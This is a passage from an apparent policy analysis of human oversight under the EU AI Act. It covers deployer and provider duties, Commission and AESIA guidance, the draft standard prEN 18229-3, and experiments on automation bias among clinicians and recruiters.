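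Many deployers seem to underestimate these duties. Abhishek Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations, reports that they often expect the vendor's paperwork to cover their own processes, and that they point to an organisational chart when asked about human oversight (Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*). He recommends recording who reviews the output, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention and whom to alert. His sample is small and probably unrepresentative, and he sells this kind of advice, but an employer without such a record would struggle to show an inspector that anyone was responsible for oversight.

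Some deployers must also describe their oversight before first using a system. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must explain how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions, and the deployer must notify the authority of the results. Private employers outside these groups do not have this duty.

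### One oversight measure from design to use

The ranking tool's instructions require a recruiter to read ten applications chosen at random from the lower ranks, to catch suitable applicants whom the tool has placed too low. Several parties must act on this requirement before anyone reads an application.

| Step | Relevant rule | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The provider chooses the measure | Articles 14(3) and 16(a) | It assumes that recruiters have time, without asking any |
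| The provider describes it in the instructions | Article 13(3)(d) | The entry omits how long the reading takes |
| The employer receives the instructions | Article 26(1) | They stay with the IT department |
| The employer assigns a recruiter | Article 26(2) and (3) | The recruiter is well trained but has only 30 minutes |
| The recruiter reads the applications | No separate duty on the recruiter | The recruiter opens all ten and skims them |
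| Experience reaches the provider | Articles 26(5) and 72 | The logs show ten opened files, so nobody reports a problem |

If a suitable applicant is rejected, the provider can show with documents that it identified a sensible oversight measure and described it correctly, and the employer can show that it assigned a trained recruiter who opened every file. The measure failed because reading the files takes longer than the employer allowed, and neither company had to record how long it takes.

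The provider has a commercial reason to leave the figure out. A recruiter needs 200 minutes to read fifty applications without the tool, so a provider that tells customers to allow 80 minutes is advertising a saving of 120 minutes. A competitor that gives no figure can let customers imagine a larger saving.

Article 14 gives an authority some grounds to object, because measures left to the deployer must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and a measure that few employers could realistically staff does not meet that requirement. Punzi and colleagues turn this into practical questions for providers: whether the deployer's measures are feasible, whether the instructions explain how to carry them out, and whether the provider and deployer exchange feedback as new risks emerge. A provider that asked three employers how long they allow for each vacancy would probably discover the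 problem before selling the tool.

When oversight fails, the recruiter is the easiest person to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person who reviews 300 proposals a day and approves them as readily as research on automation bias predicts. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for such a reviewer, who is held responsible for a failure without having the authority or information to prevent it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Melanie Fink also warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", and she is concerned that more intensive human oversight could come with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

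The AI Act gives companies little basis for shifting responsibility to the employee who oversees a system. The fines in Article 99(4) apply to providers, deployers and other organisations involved in supplying or assessing AI, not to that employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a reviewer's approval does not transfer a company's accountability under data protection law. But it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's work. An employer may still discipline a recruiter for missing an error. Whether that is fair, or lawful under employment law, depends on whether the recruiter had a real chance to catch it.

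### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties under Article 16, possibly without realising it. Under Article 25(1), this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

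The last case could catch many employers. If a personnel department uses a general-purpose chatbot to score job applications, and the chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment, the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to design the oversight, document the system and complete a conformity assessment, even though it did not build the chatbot.

The original provider must help in such cases. The Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A refusal can now lead to a fine under Article 99(4). But a provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies can easily say this in their terms of use, and the employer would then have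 to meet the duties without the information.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Building an oversight measure into the system gives the measure legal as well as technical protection. For example, the ranking tool's provider could build the random check into the software, so that the final list stays locked until a recruiter has opened the ten applications. An employer that had its IT department remove the lock might well affect the tool's compliance with Article 14 and so become its provider. If the check appears only in the instructions, an employer that skips it breaches Article 26 but remains a deployer.

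### Complaints and market surveillance

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be affected, so a trade union or consumer organisation could complain about the ranking tool. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

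Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement. Member states designate the authorities that supervise most Annex III systems. Financial supervisors generally supervise banks' credit-scoring systems, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise police and migration systems. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

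The ranking tool's provider rents its language model from another company, so a national authority supervises both the provider and the employer. If the model's developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and national authorities would still supervise the employers using the tool. An investigation into a poor review screen and a 30-minute schedule would then involve two authorities. They would have to cooperate, but each could reasonably suspect that the company supervised by the other was mainly at fault.

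The recruiter could make a far more detailed complaint than a rejected applicant, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documents. Since the Omnibus, they do this through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents don't show whether there was discrimination, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

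Market surveillance authorities have access to a provider's documentation and training data, and to the source code if other checks prove insufficient. They can inspect premises, so an inspector could in principle watch recruiters at work. If an authority finds a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and does not comply with the Act, it must order corrective action within 15 working days at most. If the company does not respond adequately, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

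Missing paperwork is the easiest breach to establish. Article 83 lists formal failures, such as a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity or registration, which an official can check from a desk. Article 82 is more useful when the paperwork is in order but the oversight doesn't work. It lets an authority demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The authority needs evidence of that risk. In hiring, for example, it could compare the applicants recruiters rejected with those a careful second reader would have kept.

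Not every country has an authority ready to do this work. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor in early August 2026, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. The postponement gives such countries until December 2027 to get ready, when the first complaints about breaches of Articles 16 and 26 can arrive.

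## How the Commission, national authorities and standards bodies read the duties

Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will have to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means in Article 13 and what "effectively" means in Article 14, but providers need to know while they are still designing their systems. The Commission, Spain's AI agency and the European standards bodies have worked on answers. Nothing they have written on the two articles is binding, and much of it is still in draft.

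### Why human involvement does not change the classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* of 19 May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of an Annex III system. Under the draft, a provider cannot keep its system out of the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and a recruiter who checks a ranking does not change the purpose of the ranking tool. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

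If a promise of human review took a system out of the high-risk category, a provider could promise that a recruiter will check every ranking, and Article 14 would then no longer require the provider to make proper checking possible.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly, through the four exceptions in Article 6(3). A provider may cite the human part of a process to show how small the system's own task is, but it cannot exempt the system simply by requiring human involvement. The Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly, as its examples show.

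| Exception | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them, or marking documents as "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality reports | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
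| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The last row matters most for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worried that a tool people rely on heavily could fall outside Article 14 because it merely supports a human assessment. The Commission does not consider a tool preparatory if it makes a specific recommendation about a case, however carefully the official considers that recommendation. Article 14 would therefore still cover most tools that people are likely to rely on too much.

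The Commission describes what it expects of a human review when it explains the exception for pattern detection. The Act lets a pattern-detection system influence a completed assessment only after "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive one. The reviewer has to consider the elements of the original assessment along with the system's result, and the system has to explain a discrepancy as well as flag it. By analogy, a recruiter would have to read the application as well as the score. An authority could apply this description to Article 14, but the Commission did not write it for that purpose, and "meaningful" is hardly more precise than Article 14's "effectively".

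Splitting a system into parts does not help the provider avoid high-risk classification either. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results. The Commission would assess the three together if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

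In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its past hiring decisions, and the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the exception is unavailable. The same rule could apply to an employer that wanted to use AI to find out which recruiters had stopped reading applications. The monitoring system might then itself be high-risk and require human oversight.

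The draft also affects companies that sell general-purpose chatbots. If a company presents its chatbot as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission would treat those high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's own examples promote it. In that case the company would have to give employers the instructions that Article 13 requires and design the chatbot for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. An employer that used the chatbot to score applications would not have to take on those duties.

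### Guidelines that have yet to appear

The draft was late. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a German law firm, notes that the classification guidelines had been expected by 2 February 2026. The Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The privacy software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable.

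Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it should keep a record of its reasons.

These guidelines deal only with whether a system is high-risk. For Articles 13 and 14, providers are waiting for other guidelines. In its work plan for 2026, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised one set on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. With less than a month of the year left, it does not seem to have published either.

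The Commission published guidelines on transparency in July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). They cover Article 50, not Article 13, so a provider would have to look elsewhere for advice on its instructions for use.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Deployers covered by Article 27 will have to use the final template, which follows that article's list of contents, including human oversight. A benefits agency may therefore receive an official form for describing its human oversight before the Commission has explained what Article 14 requires.

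### Spain's guide to human oversight

Spain's AESIA (2025) gives more practical advice in a separate guide to Article 14. The guide grew out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", in which companies and authorities worked out together how to comply with the Act. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the standards develop. It uses two invented systems as examples throughout, one that proposes amounts of aid for poor families and one that calculates doses for an insulin pump.

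AESIA sorts the five abilities in Article 14(4) into two groups. The first covers understanding a system and interpreting its output, for which AESIA largely refers readers to its transparency guide. It groups the other three (awareness of automation bias, the power to override, and the power to stop the system) under autonomy.

Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer observes whether people notice. In the insulin example, the system suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in normal operation could harm a patient.

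The provider of the ranking tool could do the same with practice applications, for instance by giving a well-qualified applicant a score of 12. This seems much better than a banner about automation bias, because the employer learns what its recruiters do, not just what they have been told. But recruiters in a training session may expect errors and look harder than they would in their normal work. AESIA also gives no figure for how many planted errors an overseer should catch.

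The guide is less convincing on how often a person should intervene. AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk systems it usually recommends approval of each action, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. Yet AESIA says near the start of the guide that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

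Approving each dose makes sense for the insulin pump, because a single wrong dose can be dangerous. But properly approving all fifty of the ranking tool's scores would take a recruiter as long as reading the applications without the tool. An employer under pressure could nominally follow AESIA's recommendation by having the recruiter click "confirm" on all fifty scores without checking them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in a 2025 paper on automated decisions, and its definition does not require approval of each output. Article 14 is compatible with oversight with or without such approval, since it ties the measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The EDPS's definition seems the better starting point, with approval of each output required only where one error can do serious or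 irreversible harm.

AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did, although Article 12 does not expressly require either entry for a ranking tool.

The guide departs from the Act in places. Under AESIA's summary of Article 14(3), the provider supplies the measures and the deployer carries them out, which leaves out the provider's option of building a measure into the product. AESIA also explains the rule on automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) as a reminder that the people who interact with the system have final responsibility for a decision, but the rule is about how the system should help people resist overreliance.

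The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that a provider and deployer can prepare. Twenty-four are requirement documents and manuals for other articles, such as those on data governance and cybersecurity. One is a manual describing the forced error mode, but no document has to contain the results, so a company could complete all 32 without finding out whether anyone caught the planted errors.

### How a standard makes a requirement testable

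A guideline offers an interpretation, while a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has a legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If a provider has followed the standard, an authority that doubts the system has to show why it still fails to comply. Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to justify their own solution without relying on the presumption.

To have that effect, a standard has to replace general words with criteria an assessor can check. Article 14(4)(e), for example, requires a system to stop "in a safe state". For a device that monitors patients during surgery, a standard could define the safe state as one in which the basic alarms keep working, set a maximum time for reaching it, and describe how to measure that time. Two assessors testing the same device would then probably reach the same result.

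The word "effectively" is harder to turn into a technical requirement because effective oversight depends on the person doing it. A standard could prescribe features, such as an override control on every screen. These are easy to check, but a recruiter may never use them. It could instead prescribe a result, for instance that trained recruiters find a certain share of the tool's errors within a certain time. That is much closer to what Article 14(1) requires, but it is more expensive to test, and someone has to choose the share and the time limit. A compromise would be to require providers to run such a test and document the result, without setting a pass mark.

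### The draft standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are developing the AI standards in a joint committee. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to the German standards institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). AESIA's guide still refers to an earlier project that combined logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document.

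DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which shows the subjects it covers but not what providers must do about them. Several headings concern points that Article 14 leaves open.

| Heading in the draft | What Article 14 leaves open | Question for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How quickly an overseer must be able to act | How long does a recruiter have before the rejections go out? |
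| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What to do if a system is too fast for people | Can the tool wait for the recruiter? |
| Overload and conflict | How much work one overseer can handle | How many rankings can a recruiter check in a day? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much the provider may leave to the deployer | Is it acceptable to rely on the employer to check ten random applications? |
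| Testing for automation bias | Whether awareness is enough | Do recruiters follow the tool when it is wrong? |

The heading on reaction time brings back the idea of speed, which the legislators dropped from the 2021 proposal. Without a time limit, a provider can call a control effective even if nobody could use it in time to prevent damage.

"Overload" is perhaps the most promising topic in the table of contents, because Article 14(4) does not mention workload. A standard could require the provider to work out how many rankings one person can check and to put that number in the instructions, which the employer has to follow. Because the standard applies to providers, it cannot make an employer hire more recruiters.

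The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings alone do not define these terms, but their ordinary meaning is fairly clear. In retrospective review, a recruiter might check last month's rankings. In alert-triggered intervention, the recruiter might step in when the tool reports that it cannot read a CV. In continuous monitoring, an anaesthetist might watch a patient's vital signs throughout an operation.

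All of these measures can fail. A recruiter who reviews last month's rankings may find an error only after the employer has hired someone else. A system can raise alerts only about problems it detects, and a tool may misread a scanned CV without detecting the error. Continuous monitoring requires someone to stay attentive for hours while almost nothing happens. A sensible standard would base the choice of measure on how quickly harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it, and the draft does place reaction time under risk management, before the measures.

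AESIA usually recommends that a person approve an output before it takes effect, but the general measures have no separate heading for this. It may still fit under retrospective review, since a recruiter, for example, checks a ranking after the tool has produced it but before the employer acts on it. If the definitions exclude such approval, Spanish providers could face a standard and a national guide that favour different forms of oversight.

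The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing. The testing clause could go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness, and would fit Laux and Ruschemeier's view that authorities should ask whether the measures work in practice. However, both clauses begin on page 21, as does the next one, on interpreting outputs, so everything the draft contains on automation bias fits on a single page. That leaves little space for a full test method with sample sizes and pass marks. The rules for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26.

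The draft also has separate clauses on the overseer's power to disregard an output, override it, reverse it and bring the system to a safe state. For example, a recruiter disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by moving the applicant up the list, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection. Article 14(4)(d) lists disregarding, overriding and reversing together, which led Wojdyło to ask whether every system must allow reversal, a question the draft's clause on reversal could settle.

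For remote biometric identification, one clause of the draft covers technical ways to prevent the use of unreviewed matches, and another covers the independence of the reviewers. These correspond to the rule in Article 14(5) that two people must verify a match "separately". The draft could turn that requirement into a feature that an assessor can check.

An annex at the end shows how the standard corresponds to the AI Act. This matters because the presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. If the final version left out part of Article 14, a provider could follow every clause of the standard and still have to prove by other means that it complied with that part.

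### The transparency draft and the missed deadlines

Less is known about prEN 18229-2, the draft standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a database of standards, describes it as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

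That breadth makes the dispute about explanations harder to resolve. Schnurr wanted standards for each field to identify when a provider must explain individual outputs. A single document covering surgical robots, credit scores and CV rankings can require the provider to consider who will read an explanation and why, but it can hardly specify what a loan officer needs to know about one refused application.

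The standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission updated its request and gave them until August 2025, which they also missed. As of October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

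The quality management standard helps providers with Article 17, which concerns their internal procedures. It does not cover what a recruiter should see on a review screen or what belongs in the instructions for use. No standard yet gives providers the presumption of conformity with Articles 13 and 14.

The consultation on the oversight draft closed less than fourteen months before the rules for Annex III systems, already postponed once, begin to apply. In that time the committee must address the comments and agree on a final text, and the Commission must decide whether to cite it. Providers cannot wait until the last day, because a company that learns in November 2027 that it should have tested its review screen with recruiters will have no time to redesign it. Many will have to work from the draft, even though its clauses may change.

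### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

The delay is a practical problem, but a more fundamental objection is that private organisations are deciding how much protection people get. A standards committee relies mostly on engineering when it limits how fast a lift door may close, but when it decides how many of a ranking tool's errors recruiters may miss, it is weighing the interests of wrongly rejected applicants against the cost of recruiters' time. No parliament votes on the result. The experts on the committee often work for companies that will have to follow the standard, while no employer pays anyone to attend on behalf of job applicants as a group. A trade union that wanted its own copy of the oversight draft had to pay DIN at least €105.20.

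The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised the process. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she called on the Commission to make it more transparent. She addressed the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC because her office investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and those two bodies are private associations. Public control over their work is therefore indirect.

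Defenders of the system can reply that the legislators have already made the political choices. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a standard only describes one way to achieve it. The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to cite them, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to an inadequate one. The AI Act calls for balanced representation of interests in standards committees. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P) that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Without standards, each provider would decide for itself what "effectively" means, with even less public scrutiny.

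This reply is strongest for technical matters, such as how a system should reach a safe state, and weaker where Article 14 leaves a choice about rights. A voluntary standard can become the rule in practice, because a small software company can seldom afford to depart from it and defend its own method before an authority. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, but after years of delay it would be under pressure to accept one.

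The two kinds of decision can be partly separated. Interface design experts are well placed to say how a provider should test whether recruiters notice errors, and a standard could require every provider to run that test and report the result to deployers. Legislators, authorities and courts should decide how many missed errors are too many, because they have to answer for their decisions in public.

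## How well human overseers catch a system's errors

An overseer can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by changing a right one. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer changes. A recruiter who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, while one who reverses every yes-or-no recommendation has a catch rate and a false override rate of 100%. Article 14 assumes that people can do better than either recruiter, and researchers have tested this mainly on doctors and recruiters.

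### Clinicians reading scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14's rule on automation bias fails in practice, and presents as proof an experiment in which this bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. In the experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order. With AI help they made 290 wrong diagnoses. In 132 of these, the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its mistake.

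That percentage does not show how few errors remained. Without the AI, the same clinicians made about 1,020 errors in 8,000 readings. The published results can also be used to calculate how accurate the clinicians were when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Share of right diagnoses | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 87% | 96% |
| Readings where the AI was right (91% of the total) | 88% | 99% |
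| Readings where the AI was wrong (9% of the total) | 77% | 67% |

The clinicians' catch rate was therefore about 67%, and their false override rate was under 1%. The AI sometimes misled them, since they would have got 77% of its difficult cases right without it. The 132 cases may overstate this bias, because people do not always give the same answer twice. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong.

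The precautions helped little, which is more worrying for Article 14. Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. During the test, a coloured bar marked uncertain diagnoses. These precautions are close to what points (a) to (c) of Article 14(4) require, yet the AI misled clinicians most often when its stated confidence was only 25%. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that it had misled them.

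The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

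| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. Two differences between the experiments may explain the gap in their results: a rating on a scale leaves more room for doubt than a torn ligament, and the ten perfect suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A provider could not copy either result into its instructions for use as a general catch rate.

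### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis can be checked against the right answer, but a biased recommendation about one applicant may look reasonable. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct such recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

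The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

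The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Participants were also free to ignore the recommendation, so they had most of what Articles 13 and 14 would give an overseer.

| Group | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
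|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The preference for women disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals did not correct the discriminatory system and followed it as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either one blindly. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

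The AI influenced each choice only slightly, but always in the same direction, and over thousands of choices this turned a preference for women into one for men. Participants overrode the AI often, but they did so partly to suit their own preferences, which did nothing to remove its bias, so a high override rate is not evidence of good oversight.

Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the payment scheme also discouraged participants from correcting the model's bias. In the hiring task, the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85%), so participants who compensated for its bias risked earning less. But employers can create the same conflict. In interviews after the experiment, thirteen volunteers from the study said that when fairness and the company's interests conflicted in their own work, they put the company first. The Commission's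 own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

People followed the AI's recommendations much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants for interview. The CVs were about equally good, and names and club memberships signalled whether an applicant was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose white and other applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that even when the AI was severely biased, people's decisions were only slightly less biased than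 its recommendations.

The equal quality of the CVs probably explains much of the contrast with the Commission's experiment. If three applicants look equally good, a recommendation is a convenient way to choose between them, and following it is not a mistake in the individual case. The Italian and German professionals saw real differences between applicants and had stated their own preferences beforehand. Recruiters face both situations, but near the cut-off of a long ranking they often compare applicants who look much the same.

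### Why people follow wrong advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts the classic explanation, which comes from a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people who rely on automated advice are saving attention, and that they skip their own checks most readily when they have a lot to do. A recruiter with 90 seconds per application may therefore accept a wrong score without believing it is more reliable than their own judgement.

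The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did the simple task of checking labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The first finding suggests that reviewers will correct fewer errors if the review screen makes overriding the system harder than confirming its output.

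Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. Most of the experiments above measured errors of commission. Omission may do more damage with a ranking tool, because the recruiter never opens the application of a good candidate ranked 38th and so sees no wrong recommendation to question.

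The evidence on other suspected causes is weaker than guidance for employers often implies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that researchers have not settled whether inexperience, mental workload or overconfidence consistently increases the bias. Results on time pressure also conflict, perhaps because its effect depends on the task. A recruiter given 90 seconds for an application that takes four minutes to read cannot read all of it, but the experiments do not establish that a recruiter who already has enough time would catch more errors with twice as much.

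### Explanations, warnings and training

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice errors, as supporters of explainable AI hope. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states judged nine short case descriptions of seriously ill patients, some with help from a deliberately biased AI. Some clinicians saw images showing which parts of an X-ray the AI had relied on. The biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

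Repeated use does not seem to solve the problem either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports their own experiment, in which people used an algorithm over several rounds and had an explanation of how it worked, but still failed to learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Designers can test an explanation against that condition. For example, if the ranking tool misreads a scanned CV, a review screen that shows the extracted work experience beside the original page lets the recruiter see the mistake at a glance. If the screen shows only that "experience" lowered the score by eleven points, the recruiter has to read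 the whole CV to find out whether that was right, so the explanation saves no effort.

Warnings have not worked well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. Together with the knee study, this suggests that a provider will achieve little by meeting the duty of awareness with a warning banner. People may accept that a system makes mistakes in general and still not suspect that a particular output is wrong.

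Training has shown some effect, but the evidence is limited. In the CV experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links social groups with ideas such as high status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test is cheap, and companies already use similar ones in bias training. But participants took it in the same session as the hiring task, so the experiment did not measure whether the effect lasts.

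*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps existing reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommend remedies such as training, transparency and human involvement without pooling evidence on whether these work. An employer that buys a course on automation bias therefore cannot assume that anyone has measured its effect on how many errors overseers catch.

### Forced delay and withheld advice

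Another approach is the "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by hiding it until they have recorded their own judgement. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in simple one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the cognitive forcing functions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A provider has to sell its product, so it has a reason to choose a milder version that users don't mind but that may do little to reduce overreliance.

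Forcing functions can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because violence is very hard to predict, so people's unaided first judgements are a poor check on the AI's recommendations. Forcing functions seem most promising where overseers can form a sound opinion of their own.

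The knee researchers proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis where it was likely to mislead. Using the existing answers, they calculated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77 and total errors from 290 to 265. The number of errors that the AI helped clinicians correct would have fallen only from 833 to 806. No clinician worked with the modified system. Two of the researchers were employees of a medical AI company.

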